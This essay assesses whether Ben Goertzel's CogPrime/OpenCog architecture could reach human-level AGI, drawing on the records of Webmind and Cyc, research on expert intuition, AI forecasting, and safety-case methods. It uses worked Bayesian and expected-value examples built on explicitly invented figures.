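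The earlier projects most similar to CogPrime are its own predecessors. Goertzel's first AI company, Webmind, had more than 100 employees at its height. In the interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira says that Yudkowsky once gave a talk at Webmind arguing that the company should stop what it was doing. Webmind closed in 2001 after the dot-com bubble burst. Goertzel believed at the time that it had been close to success.

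Few people would now say any company was close to human-level AGI in 2001. Webmind closed because it ran out of money, so its closure is not strong evidence against its design. The episode is better evidence that Goertzel overestimated how close he was, since he later worked for years on substantially different designs without reaching human-level AGI.

Ben Goertzel developed the Novamente Cognition Engine, and in 2008 his team released part of its code as OpenCog. The Singularity Institute sponsored some of the early work. By 2011 OpenCog had developers in several countries and a two-year project in Hong Kong. The goal in its roadmap at the time was human-level AGI in about a decade, and a member of the Hong Kong team estimated it would take about 20 years at most.

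By 2012 the team had built only part of CogPrime. The percentage completed would not have shown how close it was to working, because some parts mattered more than others. MOSES and PLN existed as code, but synergy between components had appeared only in simple cases. The project could have looked well advanced by a count of its modules and barely begun by a count of the links between them.

The decade passed without a human-level system. The 20-year estimate runs until 2031, but it depended on "adequate funding", and nobody specified how much would be adequate, which makes the estimate hard to prove wrong. Goertzel's later venture SingularityNET, a decentralised marketplace for AI services, raised about $36 million in 2017 by selling digital tokens. It had other things to pay for besides OpenCog, so a defender can still say that the design never had enough money.

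A more specific claim from 2011 was that existing hardware and software were good enough and that the design needed no major conceptual breakthrough. The later decision to rewrite the whole framework as Hyperon counts against the software part of that claim, since the old code had become difficult to use and scale. Hyperon keeps the AtomSpace, now designed to run across many computers, and adds a programming language called MeTTa, in which programs can inspect and change themselves. The team released an early version in 2024, but it was a tool for building an AGI, and its release did not show that the core theories were right.

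In 2026 Goertzel was still working towards AGI through Hyperon, which the project's website presented as an AGI framework. A related system, OmegaClaw, also had public code. Neither seems to have been independently tested for cognitive synergy, for example by comparing scores on unfamiliar tasks with and without the exchange of unfinished work between components. Someone assessing the design in late 2026 therefore knows more than they would have in 2012 about how long the engineering takes, but not much more about whether the finished design would think.

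Shapira reports that Goertzel expects human-level AGI by 2029, a date Goertzel says he already agreed with when the inventor Ray Kurzweil published it in 2005. The forecast is about the whole field, so it could come true without being evidence that CogPrime works, for instance if a company reached AGI by enlarging a language model. Goertzel also says that nobody foresaw the pattern in which AI software has been reaching human-level abilities.

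The dates he predicted for his own project have proved wrong, but the date he predicted for the field is still open and now seems less strange than it did in 2005. A funder should give more weight to the project's dates, because the funder would be paying for the project.

### Four ways of falling short

A project can fall short because its design was wrong, because nobody finished it, because the money ran out, or because it succeeded only at something narrower than it aimed for. Only a wrong design is direct evidence against the project's ideas.

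Suppose that in 2011 a judge gave CogPrime a 20% chance of being a workable design, and thought that a workable design had a 50% chance of reaching human level by 2021. If the judge later learns only that no such system appeared, the chance that the design works becomes

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 11%

If the judge had given the schedule only a 10% chance, the figure would be about 18%. The missed date should therefore have lowered confidence in the design more among supporters who were sure in 2011 that a decade was enough than among people who thought the schedule absurd.

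This changes if the judge also learns that the team never finished building the system. The estimate then depends on whether a workable design was less likely than an unworkable one to remain unfinished. If both had a 90% chance of being unfinished by 2021, the judge learns nothing about the design, and the estimate stays at 20%. A defender of OpenCog would argue roughly this.

An unworkable design is probably more likely to remain unfinished than a workable one. It may be too complicated to finish, or each attempt to connect two components may expose an unforeseen problem. Money may also run out because funders saw disappointing results. If a workable design had a 75% chance of remaining unfinished and an unworkable one a 90% chance, one unfinished project would lower the estimate that the design works only modestly, from 20% to about 17%. A long series of similar projects that all ended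 unfinished would be more concerning, because bad luck would be a less plausible explanation.

Of these projects, Cyc comes closest to having failed because of its design. It had steady funding for decades, kept the same leader and reached the number of axioms at which it was supposed to start learning. A particular claim about how a machine could acquire common sense failed, but the record does not show that a large store of explicit knowledge would be useless to a system that had learned in some other way.

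Success at a narrower aim is the easiest of the four outcomes to misread. Soar's simulated pilots and ACT-R's tutoring software are good results, but they would be evidence of progress towards general intelligence only if each new application had needed much less new knowledge and programming than the one before. A judge can check this by asking how many person-months each application took and how much of that work the next one reused.

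### What Hanson and Yudkowsky made of Cyc

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that EURISKO, which Lenat built before he "started wasting his life on Cyc", might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever made. The economist Robin Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, that anyone who admired EURISKO so much should take seriously the lesson Lenat had drawn from it.

As Hanson understood it, the lesson was that researchers overrate architecture, and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, a problem made worse by starting each project from scratch. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha had made the same point in 1993, when they called content "the bottleneck or chokepoint to achieving AI". Hanson accepted that critics could question many of Cyc's choices, but any large project has to make such choices, and he did not think any was obviously a serious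 mistake.

Yudkowsky answered with little more than a list of his earlier essays. Hanson took their main points to be that elegant probabilistic methods work much better than messy logics, and that a mind should generate specific knowledge from general principles instead of being told it piece by piece. Yudkowsky also argued in them that the words in a database lack the hidden machinery that gives them meaning in a human mind. A program might store the statement that apples fall without being able to imagine an apple falling. Hanson doubted that Lenat's team would disagree with any of this.

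Looking at Cyc's record, Hanson saw a unique collection of knowledge that other systems would eventually need, while Yudkowsky saw decades of work on the wrong problem. If Cyc had succeeded, it would have supported Hanson's view. Its lack of success by 2008 could not settle the disagreement, because Hanson could say that Cyc had not yet collected enough knowledge, and he did not expect it to lead to human-level AI soon.

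Hanson made two claims that later events could test. He said that serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot was nearly as important as Lenat thought, and that AI systems that could use Cyc should be feasible well before systems that could use ordinary human writing. Someone in the discussion replied, "I can't take that for granted." The developers of large language models trained them directly on ordinary writing, and Cyc played no important part in their success.

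His more general point held up better. Language models became capable partly by absorbing an enormous amount of content, while the basic design of the network stayed much the same. Yudkowsky was right to doubt that people could build understanding by adding one statement at a time, but language models do not much resemble the elegant probabilistic methods that Hanson took him to prefer. A comment on MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] I Heart CYC*, a later repost, suggested that if architecture was overrated, AI systems might be learning slowly because computers were not powerful enough. In hindsight, this third explanation was at least as good as either of the original two.

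People still disagree about what to learn from Cyc. Wolfram (2023) calls it "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* and concludes that a system needs more than the framework of logic. Marcus writes in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done". Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) report in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource persists. A supporter of CogPrime could cite Wolfram's conclusion, since Goertzel's design combines logic with several other methods, but this would only show that CogPrime avoids one of Cyc's possible mistakes.

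### The class that neural networks belonged to

A reference class can also mislead. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers hoped to build neural networks that would organise themselves and learn almost from scratch. According to the article that Afflictor reprints, most researchers had decided by the 1970s that learning was hopelessly difficult. Lenat later said he took on Cyc reluctantly, after concluding in the early 1980s that machine learning "would probably never scale up". Someone relying on the record at that time would have wrongly given neural networks poor odds.

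A bad record still matters. People remember neural networks because they recovered, and forget the approaches that never did. If 20 approaches had equally poor records and only one later succeeded, judging by the record would have been right for the other 19.

Neural networks had also been useful in small ways before they became famous. By the late 1990s, banks were using them to read handwritten cheques. Researchers could make a network larger without redesigning it, and the early networks had mostly lacked data and computing power, both of which became much cheaper. Someone who asked what had held the earlier networks back, and whether that obstacle was disappearing, could have given them better odds than their record alone suggested.

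Faster computers hardly helped Cyc, because its obstacle was the time people needed to write axioms. CogPrime's obstacle is combinatorial explosion. If a search triples in size with every extra inference, a thousand times more computing power lets the system reason only about six inferences further. If synergy among CogPrime's components cut that growth to 50% per inference, the same increase in power would let it reason about 17 inferences further. Cheaper hardware alone is therefore a weak reason to expect CogPrime to do better than earlier projects of its kind. A measurement showing that its components slow the growth of the search would be a much stronger reason.

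## How much weight intuition deserves

Ben Goertzel's confidence in his OpenCog design went beyond the arguments he published for it. In May 2012, at the end of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he wrote that he had "a strong intuition that OpenCog can be made into a human-level general intelligence", but admitted that he could not fully justify it. He could establish by argument only that a fully implemented OpenCog might plausibly reach that level on feasible hardware.

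An intuition here is a confident judgement whose holder cannot fully state the reasons for it. Suppose Goertzel's arguments alone would persuade a funder that OpenCog had a 10% chance of working, but Goertzel intuitively puts the chance at 80%. The funder has to decide how far to raise the 10% estimate because of his intuition.

Goertzel thought that he and his critics at the Singularity Institute were all letting intuition guide their reasoning, and he called intuition a "puppet-master." Many of the critics held what he called the Scary Idea, that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of how to make it friendly would almost certainly destroy humanity. When he pressed them, they defended only the much weaker claim that a superhuman AGI might plausibly kill everyone.

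### Muehlhauser and Goertzel on informal judgement

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, had opened the dialogue by asking Goertzel how he reasoned in general. Muehlhauser's standard was "technical rationality", which combines logic, probability theory and decision theory with psychologists' findings about how people depart from them. Goertzel preferred what he called semi-formal rationality, the ordinary careful reasoning of scientists and engineers. He said it had produced science and technology, whereas technical rationality had no practical track record. He doubted that teaching people about their biases would help them more than, say, improving their workplace culture.

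Muehlhauser replied that if teaching people about biases would harm a project, the technically rational choice would be not to teach them. The answer is consistent, but it makes the ideal of technical rationality very hard to test, because any informal method that works well can count as a good approximation to it.

Goertzel advised reasoning carefully but also listening to "your heart, gut and intuition", even when the reasons behind them aren't apparent. Muehlhauser found this too vague and asked how anyone would program an AI to follow it. Goertzel's criticism of Cox's argument showed that he did not accept probability as the one correct way to reason, though he wasn't hostile to it.

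Neither man had a way to decide how far to trust a hunch that was stronger than the argument for it. Someone who has estimated how reliable a hunch is can use probability theory to combine it with other evidence, but the theory does not supply that estimate. Goertzel's advice doesn't include a way to recognise when a gut feeling is wrong.

### Wei Dai's proposal

A few days later Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote regularly on LessWrong, took up the problem in *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?* (2012). He thought bystanders usually estimate how reliable each side's intuitions are and mix the two positions accordingly, often without noticing. He suggested doing this deliberately, by considering which mental processes probably produced the intuition, how many people share it, and how accurate each holder's past intuitions were.

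Suppose Goertzel intuitively puts OpenCog's chance of working at 80% and a sceptic puts it at 2%. A bystander who gives Goertzel's estimate a weight of one-fifth arrives at about 18%, and one who weights the two equally arrives at 41%. The answer depends mostly on the weights, so information about how reliable each person's intuition is would be more useful to the bystander than further argument.

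Wei Dai also suggested that the people in the dispute supply this information about themselves and pretend to be bystanders when making important decisions, relying on "reliability-adjusted" intuitions instead of their raw ones. Goertzel had already shown how difficult this would be. He had told Muehlhauser that if he had to choose between his own intuition and somebody else's, he would probably listen to his own, because he was "a fairly stubborn maverick kind of guy".

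Goertzel's track record counts against his intuition, since in 2001 he also believed that his company Webmind was close to success. He said in the dialogue that he strongly suspected precognition and extrasensory perception were real, and one reader wondered whether to take his views on AI less seriously. Another replied that it depended on how much the first reader had been relying on Goertzel's opinion. This seems right, because an odd belief about another subject is a reason to discount someone's unexplained judgements, but it doesn't affect an argument that others can check.

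An intuition shared by twenty people is much weaker evidence if they all got it from the same source than if they reached it separately. Goertzel said he attracted collaborators by interesting them enough in OpenCog that they developed their own intuitions about it. One participant in Wei Dai's discussion similarly suggested that most people who stayed on LessWrong acquired its intuitions by learning to think more like Yudkowsky.

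### What others in the discussion objected to

One participant thought the weight given to an intuition should depend on its cause. It should count as a further argument if it comes from something people would accept as evidence once tidied up, and against the conclusion if it comes from something they would normally disregard. For OpenCog, this would mean giving weight to a hunch that came from watching one component make up for another's failure, but none to a hunch that came from having spent years on the project. This is difficult to apply because people often don't know where their hunches come from.

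Others wanted to do without intuition. One thought that only a proof or an experiment could move people who had made up their minds, and asked to see a program that improved itself, even in some narrow way. The complete OpenCog system had neither a proof nor a test. A more practical suggestion was for each side to predict the result of some simple test. If the predictions matched, the two sides might have been disagreeing only about words.

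A longer argument concerned mathematics. Someone pointed out that many results in topology and set theory are very counter-intuitive. Someone else replied that most are not, at least to people with training, and that mathematicians need intuition to make progress. Another participant asked whether anyone could justify, without intuition, the belief that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent. The first objector answered that mathematicians had used the axioms for a long time without finding a contradiction, that nearly everyone who had thought about the question agreed they were consistent, and that Gerhard Gentzen had proved it using assumptions that are in some ways weaker.

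That answer gives reasons to respect an intuition about arithmetic, but none of them applied to an intuition about AGI. Few people had thought hard about whether a design like CogPrime would work. They disagreed with each other and had no finished system to check their ideas against.

Several people blamed poor communication instead. One thought a third person who understood Goertzel could have explained his views better, since some readers wrongly believed he expected every AGI to be friendly to humans. A clearer explanation would have cleared up some misunderstandings. But Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated at great length how suddenly AI might improve itself, and a participant recalled that both finished with their strong intuitions fairly intact.

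### When intuition becomes a skill

Psychologists have studied the first and third of Wei Dai's criteria, the source of an intuition and its holder's record, in many professions. Gary Klein admired expert intuition after studying fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting intuitive mistakes. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed that skilled intuition develops only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise appears only under specifiable conditions.

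Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Their experience shows that experts can have reasons for a judgment even when they can't state them. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

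As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Feedback from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but his confidence persisted. He and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy because it often depends on how well the available information fits together rather than how good it is. This is a particular danger with a design such as CogPrime, whose long description gives each part a role in the whole. Someone who has mastered the design may feel very confident in it simply because it is coherent.

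Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. A software team risks a milder version of this error if it gives more time and money to the modules its leader believes in, then treats their better performance as evidence of his judgement.

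### A bad module, a good pair and a whole mind

An experienced programmer's sense that a module is badly built is the most trustworthy of the intuitions that matter here. Programmers see many modules, bad code has recognisable features, and faults often show up within weeks. A team can also test this sense by having a programmer look briefly at, say, 200 modules and judge each one, then counting the serious faults in each over the following year.

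| | Serious faults | No serious faults |
|---|---|---|
| **Programmer had a bad feeling** | 40 | 10 |
| **No bad feeling** | 30 | 120 |

The programmer had a bad feeling about 57% of the faulty modules but only 8% of the sound ones. A bad feeling therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 7, which is strong evidence of a fault even if the programmer can't explain the feeling.

A designer's sense that two modules will work well together is harder to train. Each pair may take months to connect, so a designer sees few results. As with ablations, a good or bad score can also have several explanations. One example of such an intuition is Goertzel's untested view that clustering and concept blending would help each other.

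A designer could improve the feedback by writing down a prediction for each pair before measuring it. Even then, twelve predictions would barely be enough to tell skill from luck, because someone tossing a coin would get at least nine right about 7% of the time.

The belief that the whole system will be generally intelligent meets neither condition. When Goertzel formed it, nobody had built a human-level AGI, so he could not have learned which features of a design lead to one. Professionals who are skilled at some tasks are often confident about related tasks at which they have no skill, a problem Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Goertzel's experience with program learning and uncertain logic is a good reason to trust his judgment about those components, but it helps him much less in judging what they will do together at a scale nobody has tried.

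Founders' intuitions are also weak evidence because nearly every founder has a strong intuition that their design will work. People rarely spend decades on a design they don't believe in. If 99% of the founders of workable designs have this intuition, and 95% of the founders of unworkable ones do too, then learning that a founder has it would raise a 10% estimate of the design's chance of working only to about 10.4%.

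A simple rule may do better than an expert in such cases. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical predictions. The mechanical predictions were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. This favours starting from the success rate of earlier projects, although the studies drew on many similar cases and there are few for AGI.

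### How well experts have predicted AI

Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive show what happens when experts get almost no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 such predictions made since 1950. The predicted dates often differed by 50 years or more. About a third of the predictions they classified as expert put AI 16 to 25 years away, which is convenient for predictors because it makes their work seem relevant with little risk of being proved wrong soon. They found little support for another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

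Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there was an error.

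Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the type of person who made them. He found that 54% of the AGI researchers had predicted human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers, but warned that the data were very sparse. If the difference is real, the AGI researchers may have known something the others didn't, or optimists may have been more likely to take up AGI research.

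Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish predictions about grind, meaning hard work and money, from predictions about insight. People can estimate grind fairly well, but nobody knows how to predict when someone will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala would therefore accept a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster made a good case that no new insight was necessary. The OpenCog team member who predicted success within about 20 years did claim that none was necessary, but he was relying on the same belief in the design that the sceptics questioned.

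More recently, experts have erred in the other direction on questions that are settled quickly. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts and successful general forecasters asked for forecasts of the best AI score on a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert seems to be "substantially underestimating" progress.

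This example is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The four previous leaders had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. But the Forecasting Research Institute had found similar underestimates on three earlier benchmarks. In spring 2026 it asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter measure than the usual 50%. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed. This was below the forecast, but more than seven months of the year remained.

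None of this shows whether the same experts are wrong about AGI. Their median date was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Their demanding definition required a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Expert opinion is also unsettled. *a visualization of changing agi timelines* (2026) notes that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland shifted to later dates during 2025 and then to earlier ones in 2026.

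A judge should therefore discount both a sceptic's feeling that human-level AI must be far away and an enthusiast's feeling that it is near. But the fact that the experts underestimated language models is little reason to trust Goertzel's intuition about a different kind of system.

### Trying, persuading and promising

How reliable an intuition has to be depends on what someone uses it for. Researchers must often choose what to work on before there is much evidence, and a hunch may be the best guide available. A 5% chance of success is enough if success would be worth more than 20 times the effort. The field also benefits if researchers follow different hunches, because the few who are right may discover something the majority would have missed.

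Kahneman and Klein recommend a quick precaution called a premortem. Before starting, team members imagine that the project has failed disastrously, and each spends two minutes writing down why. People find more faults in a plan when they treat its failure as certain, and the exercise lets them voice doubts they might otherwise suppress.

Goertzel remarked that a rough intuition is often enough to start even a large project, while stopping someone else's project takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. He was describing how democratic societies work, but this difference in standards is also reasonable when failure would harm only the people who chose to take part. His critics feared that success would be a disaster for everyone. If there is a serious chance that they are right, a founder's intuition is not enough to justify trying.

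Persuading others requires more openness. A founder can fairly tell donors about an intuition if the donors know that it is one and can see the record behind it. Goertzel asked for this openness when he challenged the Singularity Institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for the idea that satisfied him. By the end of the dialogue, Goertzel had made a similar admission about OpenCog.

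Announcing that a design will work needs the most support, because other people may plan around it. Anyone making that claim would need a record of correct predictions about comparable systems, and nobody had one for human-level AGI. Critics who say a design is certain to fail lack such a record too. Many earlier architectures fell short, so critics who always predict failure will usually be right, but that does not show they could recognise a design that would succeed.

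## Combining the evidence into a decision

Engineers who build railways and nuclear plants also have to judge systems that nobody can prove safe. Regulators and industry standards often require them to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The practice developed after disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, uses "assurance case" as the general term and "safety case" only for an argument that a system is safe.

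Someone assessing CogPrime can use the same form for the claim that it will work. This lets critics see which step to dispute, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

### Writing the case down

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) illustrates the method with an insulin pump. The case starts with a top claim, that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and specifies which pump, what counts as routine and what "adequately safe" means. The next level has a sub-claim for each hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The case then divides the claims further until evidence can support each one directly.

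For CogPrime, the top claim might be that the complete system, running on a specified computer and after two years of teaching, will learn at least 80% of an outside panel's unfamiliar tasks as well as a typical adult would. These figures are invented, but nobody can test the claim without figures like them. A judge might divide the claim as follows.

| Sub-claim | Evidence so far | Finding that would defeat it |
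|---|---|---|
| Each component does its own job well enough | Working code; commercial uses of MOSES | A component keeps failing on problems as large as the full system would give it |
| Components help one another when stuck | A formal model and a few simple demonstrations | Letting them exchange unfinished work solves no more problems than the same computing time without the exchange |
| This help slows the growth of the search | Theoretical argument only | The search grows as fast with help as without it |
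| Large structures form in the system's knowledge and make it more capable | Qualitative argument | The structures form, but scores on unfamiliar tasks do not rise |
| Nothing else is necessary | None | Every version scores at chance on some important kind of task |

The last row follows a recommendation that Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) make in *Assurance 2.0* for every step of such an argument. They want the top claim to follow logically from the sub-claims, so that "doubts have nowhere to hide". If the list of sub-claims may be incomplete, they suggest adding a claim with no evidence behind it, as a reminder of the gap. There is a gap of this kind between Goertzel's fourteen claims and a working mind.

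Bloomfield and Rushby call a reason for doubt a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, like the findings in the table. An undercutting defeater shows only that the evidence fails to support the claim. For example, the gene-expression study used PLN after MOSES had found its patterns, so it isn't evidence that PLN helps MOSES when MOSES is stuck. Changes to a system can also undercut old evidence. If engineers checked a testing tool on the previous version and the requirements have since changed, the check may be worthless for the new version. Goertzel's team has rewritten OpenCog as Hyperon, so there is similar doubt about whether results from the old code apply to Hyperon.

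### Confirming what one already believes

The best-known weakness of an assurance case is that its author starts from the conclusion they hope to reach. After a Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's report called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it had missed the key dangers. He thought a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft.

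Leveson argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people can always find a way to argue that a system is safe, whether or not it is, and that those who set out to prove safety will concentrate on evidence for it. She would therefore not certify a system on the basis of such an argument. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

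CogPrime is very exposed to this problem because its designer wrote the list of claims, and a description of more than a thousand pages will contain something to support each of them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a different team to write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. A countercase needs only one strong defeater. The team might look for problems on which PLN and MOSES both stall because the system lacks a concept, and then measure how often clustering and concept blending fail to supply the missing concept.

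Hawkins recommends that the team look for challenges each time it adds a level to the argument, while it can still change the design. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why the team dismissed a defeater, so that reviewers can check the reasons. "We had not yet connected all the components" would be a good reason to dismiss one only if the team had said before the test which components the test required.

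Dividing a system into components can also hide dangers. Leveson describes a safety analysis of a missile defence system that found so many ways for it to launch a missile by accident that deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component did what its designers intended. An architecture could fail in the same way after all its components had passed their tests, so the table has a separate row for the links between components.

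### Twelve claims that all have to be true

Someone judging the architecture can estimate the chance that all fourteen of Goertzel's claims are true by giving each one a probability. Leaving out the two about ethics and self-improvement reduces the list to twelve. If the claims are independent, the chance that they are all true is the product of their probabilities.

| Probability of each claim | All twelve, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
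|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 54% | 40% | 95% |
| 90% | 28% | 0% | 90% |
| 80% | 7% | 0% | 80% |

A reader who is 90% sure of each of the twelve claims, and treats them as independent, should expect at least one to be false. This is a serious objection if the design needs all twelve.

One reply is that the claims are correlated. The last two columns use a result in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) to show the highest and lowest possible probabilities that all the claims are true when nobody knows how they depend on one another. The highest is the probability of the least likely claim. To find the lowest, the judge adds up each claim's chance of being false and subtracts the total from 100%. For twelve claims that each have a 5% chance of being false, the total is 60%, which leaves 40%. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that the theory behind the claims is broadly right. If it is,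 each claim has a 98% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has an 18% chance. Each claim still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all twelve are true is about 71%, compared with 28% if the claims were independent.

The builders may also be able to replace whatever fails. If MOSES turns out to be too weak, they can try another program learner. If they could find a substitute in half of such cases, the effective probability of each claim would rise from 90% to 95%, and the combined probability for all twelve would rise from 28% to 54%.

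Goertzel says that not all of his arguments have to be completely correct. If any two of the twelve claims could be false without harm, and each has a 90% chance of being true, the combined probability is 89%. That figure is probably too high, because claim 3, on mutual help between processes, and claim 9, on the large structures that should emerge, have no obvious substitutes. If those two must be true and any two of the other ten may be false, the combined probability falls to 75%.

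These replies weaken the objection considerably, but only for readers who already find each claim likely. Someone who thinks claim 9 is indispensable and gives it a probability of 20% can't consistently give the whole set more than 20%, however closely the claims are correlated. The design might also fail to produce a working mind even if all twelve claims are true. If a reader thinks it would then have only a 30% chance of reaching human level, the 54% in the first row supports a chance of about 16%.

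### From 1% to 55%

A judge can also start from the record of earlier projects and adjust for the evidence. Suppose the judge begins with odds of 1 to 99, close to the rate suggested by the 84 architectures in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's review. The likelihood ratios below are invented.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Chance that the design works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of earlier projects | | 1 to 99 | 1% |
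| Theoretical argument for synergy | 2 | 2 to 99 | 2% |
| Demonstrations of components | 1.2 | 2.4 to 99 | 2.4% |
| Integrated demonstration on unfamiliar tasks | 5 | 12 to 99 | 11% |
| Scaling prediction, recorded in advance and confirmed | 10 | 120 to 99 | 55% |

The only evidence for CogPrime so far is its theory and the demonstrations of its components, so the estimated probability that it will work is 2.4%. The demonstrations raised the estimate only slightly, because a component such as MOSES could easily be useful even if the whole design failed. A confirmed scaling prediction would raise it much more, because a design that stops improving as it grows would rarely match an optimistic forecast.

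Bloomfield and Rushby require evidence of any kind to discriminate between a claim and its negation. A report that a system passed a certain number of tests hardly does so, since almost any system will eventually pass that many if nobody counts the failures. A video of one successful demonstration has the same weakness.

Two judges who agree on how much every piece of evidence is worth can still reach very different estimates if they start from different odds. If the judge had started from the chance of about 14% suggested by the smaller class of five ambitious projects, the existing evidence would raise it to 29% and the full set would raise it to 95%.

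The judge must also adjust each ratio for the evidence already counted. The integrated demonstration and the scaling test might use the same tasks, in which case a flaw in them could produce both successes. If the scaling result's ratio is only 4 once the demonstration is counted, the final figure is 33%. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with its own method, which assumes independence even though several measures often depend on the same dataset or model.

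A precise figure can also give a false impression of rigour. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Graydon and Holloway's review of 12 methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases, all of which could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer to rate evidence as low, medium or high, and find numbers most useful for asking "what if" questions. Here, another component demonstration worth 1.2 would raise the estimate only from 2.4% to 2.8%. A judge would learn more by asking for an integrated demonstration.

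### Counting an intuition once

The calculation leaves out Goertzel's strong intuition that OpenCog could reach human level. If the judge added it with a likelihood ratio of 3, the estimate would rise from 2.4% to 6.8%. But the ratio that matters is

P(intuition | design works, evidence already counted) / P(intuition | design fails, evidence already counted)

Suppose Goertzel's intuition came entirely from the theory and the component demonstrations. Given that evidence, he would have formed the same intuition whether or not the design would work, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 2.4%. Using a ratio of 3 would count the theory and the demonstrations twice.

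The intuition deserves some extra weight if it also reflects evidence the judge has not seen, such as unpublished runs in which one component compensated for another's failure. It would be better to see the records of those runs and count them instead of the intuition. Sceptics can also count evidence twice. The starting odds already reflect the failures of earlier architectures, so someone who doubts CogPrime because of those failures should not lower the estimate again for them.

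### Paying to find out

With a 2.4% chance of success, CogPrime probably won't work, but a test may still be worth funding. Suppose finishing the system would cost $20 million and a working design would be worth $200 million to the funder. The expected benefit is then $4.8 million, so the funder should not pay for the whole project.

Suppose an integrated test is available that a workable design would pass half the time and an unworkable one 10% of the time. The design has about an 11% chance of passing, and a pass would raise the chance that it works to about 11% as well. The expected benefit of finishing the system would then be $21.6 million, slightly more than the cost, so the funder would go ahead after a pass and stop after a failure. Averaged over both outcomes, being able to decide after seeing the result is worth about $178,000, so the funder should buy the test if it costs less.

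The test is valuable only because its result could change the decision. If a working design were worth $100 million instead, even a passing result would not justify spending $20 million, so this funder should not pay for the test.

Small stages also let a funder support several designs. Goertzel would love to see people pursue CogPrime and a dozen alternatives at the same time. If twelve designs each had an independent 2.4% chance of working, there would be a 25% chance that at least one works. In practice the chance would probably be lower, because the designs might share a mistake.

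### Technology readiness levels

Funders often rate a technology's maturity on a nine-level scale that NASA introduced. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) applies this scale to AI. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 3 they have tested separate elements, and at level 4 they have joined basic components in a laboratory to check that they work together. Levels 5 and 6 require tests in realistic or simulated conditions, and levels 7 to 9 in real use.

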